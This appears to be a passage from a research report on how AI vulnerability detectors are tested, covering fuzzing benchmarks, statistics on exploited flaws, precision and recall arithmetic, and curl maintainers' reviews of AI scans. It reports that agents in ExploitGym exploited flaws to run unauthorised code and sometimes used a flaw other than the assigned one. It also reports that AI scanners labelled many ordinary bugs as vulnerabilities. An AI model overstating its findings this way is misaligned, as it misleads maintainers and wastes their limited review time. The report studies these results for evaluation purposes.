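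About half of the candidates were discarded in the first round because the fix had an uninformative description or also dealt with unrelated issues, leaving about 1,400. Another 200 or so were dropped because the vulnerable version could not be identified or the proof of concept misbehaved. An agent then tried to build and run each project's own tests, which succeeded for about 800, and an expert's review reduced these to 615. Later rounds brought the total to 920. The benchmark therefore favours clearly described, focused fixes in well-tested projects.

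The PoCs' sizes also suggest that they came from fuzzing. Half are 523 bytes or smaller, and the largest is exactly 1,048,576 bytes (1 MB), AFL's usual limit on input size.

For a detector trained on fuzzing data, these collections are a better test than held-out generated data. Their main limitation is that, like the generated data, they omit flaws that fuzzing cannot trigger, including most logic flaws. A high score would be good evidence that the detector recognises new flaws of the kind that fuzzers find. A project could also find those flaws by joining OSS-Fuzz, so the detector would be less useful for them than for the flaws the test omits.

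If a developer trains an input classifier by fuzzing a library and then tests it on OSS-Fuzz's crashes from the same library, the training run may have triggered some of the same bugs. The IBM group checked for such overlap by running its training files on the later release, and the same check would work here. Duplicates within ARVO also need attention, because 1,550 of its entries share a fix with another entry.

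A big advantage of these collections is their size. ARVO's ten largest projects have about 220 entries each, while the IBM experiment had three flaws per library. But an input classifier protects one release, so testing it requires many flaws that work in the same release. Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 old flaws back into one version of the document software GhostPDL and could still trigger 45 of them. In 63 of the failures, the PoC triggered a shallower flaw that crashed the program before it reached the intended one. Those 45 are therefore probably easier to trigger than the rest.

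### Which flaws could an attacker use?

A flaw is disclosed once its details are public. It is exploitable if an attacker could use it to do real harm, and exploited once there is evidence of an attack that used it.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested how many of 898 real flaws AI agents could exploit. Each task gives an agent a flaw and an input that triggers it, and asks the agent to turn this into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The tasks come from three kinds of software:

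- 520 concern ordinary programs and libraries. Most of these come from OSS-Fuzz through CyberGym, and the rest are flaws that people found in the same projects by other means, such as reading the code. These had no triggering input, so a language model wrote one and the researchers checked it.
- 185 concern V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The group started with 403 reports that included a triggering input and a fix, and kept those that it could reproduce.
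- 193 concern the Linux kernel. Some come from a Google programme that collects working exploits, and others from a fuzzing service for the kernel.

The group removed the sanitizers from the ordinary programs, since they would have stopped any attack at the first memory error.

An attempt has to pass two checks. The agent must retrieve a secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it used the assigned flaw. Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 but used the assigned flaw in 120. In the rest, they had mostly found another flaw that was easier to use. Two researchers labeled 58 attempts by hand to test the judging agents. One judge matched their labels in all 58 attempts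 and the other in 56.

Across all runs, the agents together exploited 239 of the 898 flaws (27%) with standard defences switched off. This is a minimum for the number of exploitable flaws, because Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task, and a failure could mean either that the flaw is harmless or that the agent was not good enough. The results date from May 2026, and newer models may exploit more of the flaws.

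Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on the system around it. When the group switched the standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. A tester who wants only exploitable flaws must therefore specify the defences as well as the program.

On the V8 tasks, agents succeeded more often with flaws reported by people than with flaws found by a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow. If so, a test set drawn from OSS-Fuzz may contain a smaller share of exploitable flaws than one drawn from human reports.

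### Which flaws have attackers used?

Far fewer flaws have a record of real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. According to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, the list combines Garrity's own record of flaws from Project Glasswing (Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI) with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited vulnerabilities.

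Garrity compares the 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months. Many of those exploited flaws had become public in earlier years. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed list of flaws, many of them recent, and it will rise as evidence of attacks comes in. For the flaws that VulnCheck added in that half-year, evidence of exploitation came a median of 80 days after the CVE was published. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The data do not show that AI-discovered flaws are more dangerous than others, but it is too early to conclude that they are equally or less dangerous.

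A bigger problem in choosing test cases is that attackers often target software very different from OSS-Fuzz's C and C++ libraries. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the half-year. A third were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, and another 68 were in network devices such as firewalls and routers. Many flaws in web plugins would not cause a crash. A detector could do very well on ARVO and still not help with flaws in content management systems, the largest group VulnCheck recorded.

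About 23% of the 495 vulnerabilities had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. A filter trained in advance, like IBM's, would be most valuable against these early attacks. But they are hard to use as test cases, because a tester needs a copy of the exploit and attackers rarely publish theirs.

### Three successes in three trials

Each of these restrictions leaves a tester with fewer exploits, and a small test provides little information about a detector's recall. For example, a detector that catches three independent flaws out of three could still miss many others.

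If its true recall is p, this happens with probability p³. The usual exact method for a 95% confidence interval takes as its lower limit the recall at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.292

The interval therefore runs from 29.2% to 100%. If the detector had missed one of the three, the interval would cover almost the whole range, from 9.4% to 99.2%.

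The same calculation for n successes in n trials gives a lower limit of 0.025 to the power 1/n.

| Independent flaws, all caught | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29.2% |
| 23, as in VulnRepairEval | 85.2% |
| 45, as in the GhostPDL trial | 92.1% |
| 100 | 96.4% |

Even a larger sample with an imperfect score leaves noticeable uncertainty. Zhang and Chen note that when reviewers support 90 of about 100 decisions, the interval is roughly 83% to 94%.

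The trials have to be independent, so mutated copies of one exploit don't count separately. Two ARVO entries with the same fix may also represent only one flaw.

A confidence interval also applies only to the kind of flaw in the sample. Dang and colleagues found PoC reports for 21.1% of CVEs, or almost 50,000 flaws. If a detector caught all of these, its recall over the whole catalogue could still be anywhere between 21.1% and 100%, because the test would include none of the other CVEs.

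## What do trials on software in current use show?

A detector that catches every exploit in a test can still be unusable if it also flags many harmless inputs, because almost everything it examines in ordinary use is harmless. In the exploit test by Copty and colleagues, the LibXML2 classifier caught 99.99% of the malicious or rejected files and flagged 17.0% of the harmless ones. If an operator ran it on 100,000 XML files and one in 1,000 was malicious (an invented rate, but plausible for a firewall), it would flag all 100 malicious files and about 16,950 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

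The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is

precision = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

Recall can't exceed 1, so when the base rate is low, precision depends mostly on the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of one in 1,000, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1%, which is 1/170 of the LibXML2 classifier's. The LibTIFF classifier flagged only 5.8% of harmless files, but its precision at that base rate would still be 1.6%.

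These figures use the false-positive rates for the mutated files in the IBM test, and the rates for ordinary documents could be much lower.

### Choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate first

Detectors with the same F1 can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. A detector with 25% precision and 100% recall has an F1 of 40% and gives developers three false alarms for every flaw it catches. One with 100% precision and 25% recall has the same F1 but raises no false alarms. Ding and colleagues, who built the PrimeVul dataset, argue that a tool with a high F1 may be useless in practice, because F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into a single penalty even though false alarms are the main difficulty.

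Their alternative, the vulnerability detection score, is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its false-positive rate is kept within a limit developers will tolerate, such as 0.5%. A lower score is better. The tester meets the limit by adjusting the cut-off above which the detector flags a function as vulnerable. With 1,000 harmless functions in the test, the limit allows five false alarms, so the cut-off has to be just above the sixth-highest score among the harmless functions. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 caught 10% of the vulnerable functions at this limit, so its vulnerability detection score is about 90%.

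The LibXML2 classifier would do very badly on this measure. Judging by its ROC curve and published AUC, it could have caught at most about 3% of the malicious or rejected files at a false-positive limit of 0.5%, so its vulnerability detection score would be at least about 97%.

The score does not guarantee good precision, because it is measured at a fixed false-positive rate and does not account for the base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable. In PrimeVul that share is about 3%, so StarCoder2's 10% recall and 0.5% false-positive rate give a precision of about 38%. In the Real-Vul dataset, which covers whole codebases, only 0.12% of functions are known to be vulnerable, and the same two rates would give a precision of about 2%. Developers need to estimate the base rate in their own code to predict what share of alarms will be correct.

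### Asking the maintainers

In a forward-looking trial, testers run a detector on the current version of a program, report what it flags, and let the program's maintainers decide which reports are right. The share judged right is the detector's precision. A false-positive rate is harder to calculate for an agent that reads a whole project and returns five reports, because the agent doesn't score every function and there is no obvious set of harmless cases to count. Without that rate, testers can't calculate a vulnerability detection score either.

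Trials on software in current use are a strong test of whether a detector can find new flaws. If nobody has published a flaw, the testers don't need to date it or find out the model's knowledge cutoff. The base rate of flaws is also realistic, because the detector works on the code as it is.

The trial cannot measure recall, since nobody has a list of the flaws still in the program. The only direct evidence of a miss comes later, if someone else finds a flaw in code the detector had already examined.

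### Repeated scans of curl

curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has become an unusually well-documented case. It has about 176,000 lines of C code and more than 20 billion installations, and developers have fuzzed it for years. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes the results of security scans, including those that found little.

The AI tools ZeroPath and AISLE produced an early wave of reports. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, the maintainers worked through 809 possible issues and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. The fixes covered ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

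*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first scan of curl by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. Someone with access to the model ran the scan for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The team classed the other three as false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already covers. The scan also found about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false alarms.

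Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools. He also pointed out that the comparison is hard because the earlier tools had already found many of the easier bugs, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. A tool that scans a project later has fewer flaws left to find, and those are probably harder to detect.

A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The review produced 22 issues, and the project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Meanwhile, the number of vulnerabilities awaiting publication had risen from 13 to 18 in one week, so other people were still finding flaws.

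### Empty lists, then six CVEs

The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give themselves a rest. Seven reports arrived in the first week after they reopened, not the surge that Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* had wondered about. One of the seven described a new vulnerability, and by 14 August three flaws were waiting for the next release.

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reproduces a 24 August post in which Stenberg said that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. A caption also lists ZeroPath among the tools with no further findings. Fort reports that AISLE, whose system had already scanned curl in 2025, then scanned it again. The next day, Stenberg posted a count of 29 reports from AISLE and none from Mythos.

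Six of AISLE's findings became CVEs in curl 8.22.0, released on 2 September. Sources outside the company confirm the main facts. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* reports that the release included ten CVEs and that most of the reports still waiting for assessment came from AISLE. curl's own advisories credit Fort with the discoveries.

The maintainers had stopped assessing reports a few days before the release to prepare it properly, so the six CVEs do not mean that the other 23 of the 29 reports were wrong. On 5 September, Stenberg wrote that they already knew some of the waiting reports described real vulnerabilities. If all six CVEs came from the 29 reports, precision was at least 21%, and assessing the remaining reports could only raise that minimum.

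Even that minimum is uncertain, because three of the six flaws may not have been among the 29. Stenberg posted that count on 25 August, but by Fort's account, AISLE reported two of the flaws on 26 August and one on 27 August. The three could still have been included if the advisories give the date of a later, formal submission.

AISLE sells code audits, and Fort presents the result as six to zero against the two larger companies. The maintainers' decisions are good evidence that AISLE's system found real flaws after the other tools had stopped reporting any, but weaker evidence that it is the better detector. The other tools' earlier findings had already led to fixes, so the zero covers only their latest results. Fort also doesn't report the computing time or number of runs for any system, and a longer search may find more flaws regardless of the model used.

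Fort describes the six flaws as serious enough to merit a CVE, but curl rated all of them low severity, the mildest of its four levels, and the threshold for a CVE is not very high. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and earlier posts that the project had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and another organisation would list a real vulnerability if curl refused to.

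### Flaws that earlier scans had passed over

Advisories show that curl still had flaws when the list was empty. curl's *CVE-2026-80230* (2026) describes a weakness in how the program checks certificates, which affects every version from 7.45.0 to 8.21.0. curl's *CVE-2026-82209* (2026) describes a flaw involving cookies, which affects every version starting with 7.46.0. Both starting versions date from 2015, so the faulty code was in curl throughout the AI scans of 2025 and 2026.

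At least in May, the tools had covered the relevant parts of the program. The Mythos report that month listed the areas it had reviewed, including connection reuse and certificate checks for every encryption library that curl supports. AISLE later found a certificate flaw that was more than ten years old, and two more flaws in which curl could wrongly reuse a connection or a stored set of trusted certificates. A model may therefore review an area without recognising every mistake in it.

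On 15 September, three weeks after the empty lists, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a more serious flaw in the way curl uploads data, which she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two other high-severity CVEs since 2021. The maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix the flaw.

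Stenberg says that under rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file, though a crash was much more likely. The flaw is a memory error, and the May report had found "zero memory-safety vulnerabilities". The faulty code was probably present when the lists came back empty in August, because the project had stopped accepting new features on 8 August. This flaw's age is less certain than that of the two from 2015.

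Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model OSS Scanner uses, so the discovery may reflect a better model, different instructions or more attempts. Any of these would explain why a company's tools reported nothing in August and a severe flaw in September. An empty list is the result of one search with a particular model, set of instructions and amount of computing. It might show that repeating the same search is a poor use of money, but a different search could still find many flaws. curl 8.23.0, released on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

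### What counts as a correct report

In November, OSS Scanner sent curl a much larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers gave an initial verdict on all 45 vulnerability claims, which makes this the most complete of the curl trials. The table compares it with the others.

| Trial | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
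| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | Bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 by the September release | Mostly awaiting assessment |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 entirely wrong |

Of OSS Scanner's 45 reports on curl, 41 described a real problem in the code, but only five described what the curl project considers a vulnerability. Its precision was therefore 91% or 11%, depending on which reports count as correct. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the reports are high in quality but far too often describe bugs as vulnerabilities. The one report that was entirely wrong recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about.

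The maintainers had also become stricter. By November, they were deliberately rejecting more reports that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities, because they considered the problems too unlikely to hurt anyone. Stenberg gives the example of strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have received a CVE a few months earlier. Precision can therefore fall between two trials because the maintainers are stricter, as well as because the detector is worse.

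Severity may also help explain why precision was so much lower here than the 90.6% for Mythos Preview's high and critical findings in other open-source software. OSS Scanner rated 44 of its 45 curl findings low and one medium, and curl's maintainers rated all five that they accepted as low. A minor problem is much more likely than a severe one to be classed as a bug rather than a vulnerability. The outside reviewers who judged the Mythos Preview findings may also make that distinction differently than maintainers do.

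The smaller trials are too small to rank the tools. One of the five reports from the May scan was confirmed, so the 95% confidence interval for the scan's precision runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which includes OSS Scanner's 11%.

Even correct reports take time to handle. The maintainers spent days on the OSS Scanner batch, and Stenberg wrote that they might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so minor. From 26 October, curl asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help assess them. Stenberg described the maintainers as overloaded and the change as a way to survive. The number of reports a project can handle therefore depends on how many people can read them, which a fixed false-positive rate of 0.5% doesn't reflect.

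Most of the flaws in curl are also of a kind that a detector trained on fuzzing data would have trouble learning. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg attributes 14, or 17%, to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the other 67 would probably not have caused a crash that a fuzzer could record. Years of fuzzing had presumably already removed many of curl's memory errors, so such errors might make up a larger share of the flaws in a less thoroughly tested program.

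### Inserted and real flaws in one contest

Contest organisers can measure recall by planting flaws in the software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched open-source projects for flaws and wrote patches. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

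The 54 flaws amount to a recall of 77%, counting every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found. A single system would probably have a lower recall. The figure also covers only the inserted flaws, which may have been easier to find than natural ones, as LAVA's injected bugs tended to be.

No such percentage can be given for the 18 real flaws, because nobody knows how many the projects contained. Both tests ran on the same software, and the discoveries show that the systems could find mistakes developers had made by accident as well as inserted flaws. The score on inserted flaws alone could not establish this.

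### 120 crashes without a security verdict

*CAROL*, from September 2026, also combines a test on known flaws with a search for new ones. CAROL is a scheduler that runs several fuzzers on the same program and learns which of them to give processor time to. It predicts each fuzzer's likely progress from 15 signals, such as how long the fuzzer has gone without reaching new code. Running the program still determines whether an input is harmful, so CAROL is not a learned vulnerability detector.

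The known flaws came from nine programs in the Magma benchmark. Over ten 24-hour runs, CAROL triggered an average of 34.2 different bugs, compared with 28.4 to 29.0 for three other schedulers. Using the best single fuzzer for each program, chosen in hindsight, would have given 32.0. CAROL lost its advantage when the researchers removed the signals about each fuzzer's situation, which is good evidence that the signals caused it.

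They then ran the same set-up on five widely used C++ programs, including the painting program Krita and the design program FreeCAD. It found 120 previously unknown defects that cause crashes, and the researchers reported all of them to the maintainers. They counted two crashes as the same defect only if the location, the type of fault and the entry point into the program all matched, so one mistake that a file can reach through two entry points might count twice.

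The count of 120 crashes also does not separate exploitable defects from the rest. CAROL looks for faults that an attacker could trigger by supplying a file. These range from writing outside a block of memory, which might let the attacker take control of the program, to dividing by zero, which will usually just stop it. curl's maintainers classed 36 of OSS Scanner's 45 claimed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, so a similar review of the 120 crashes could leave far fewer security flaws.
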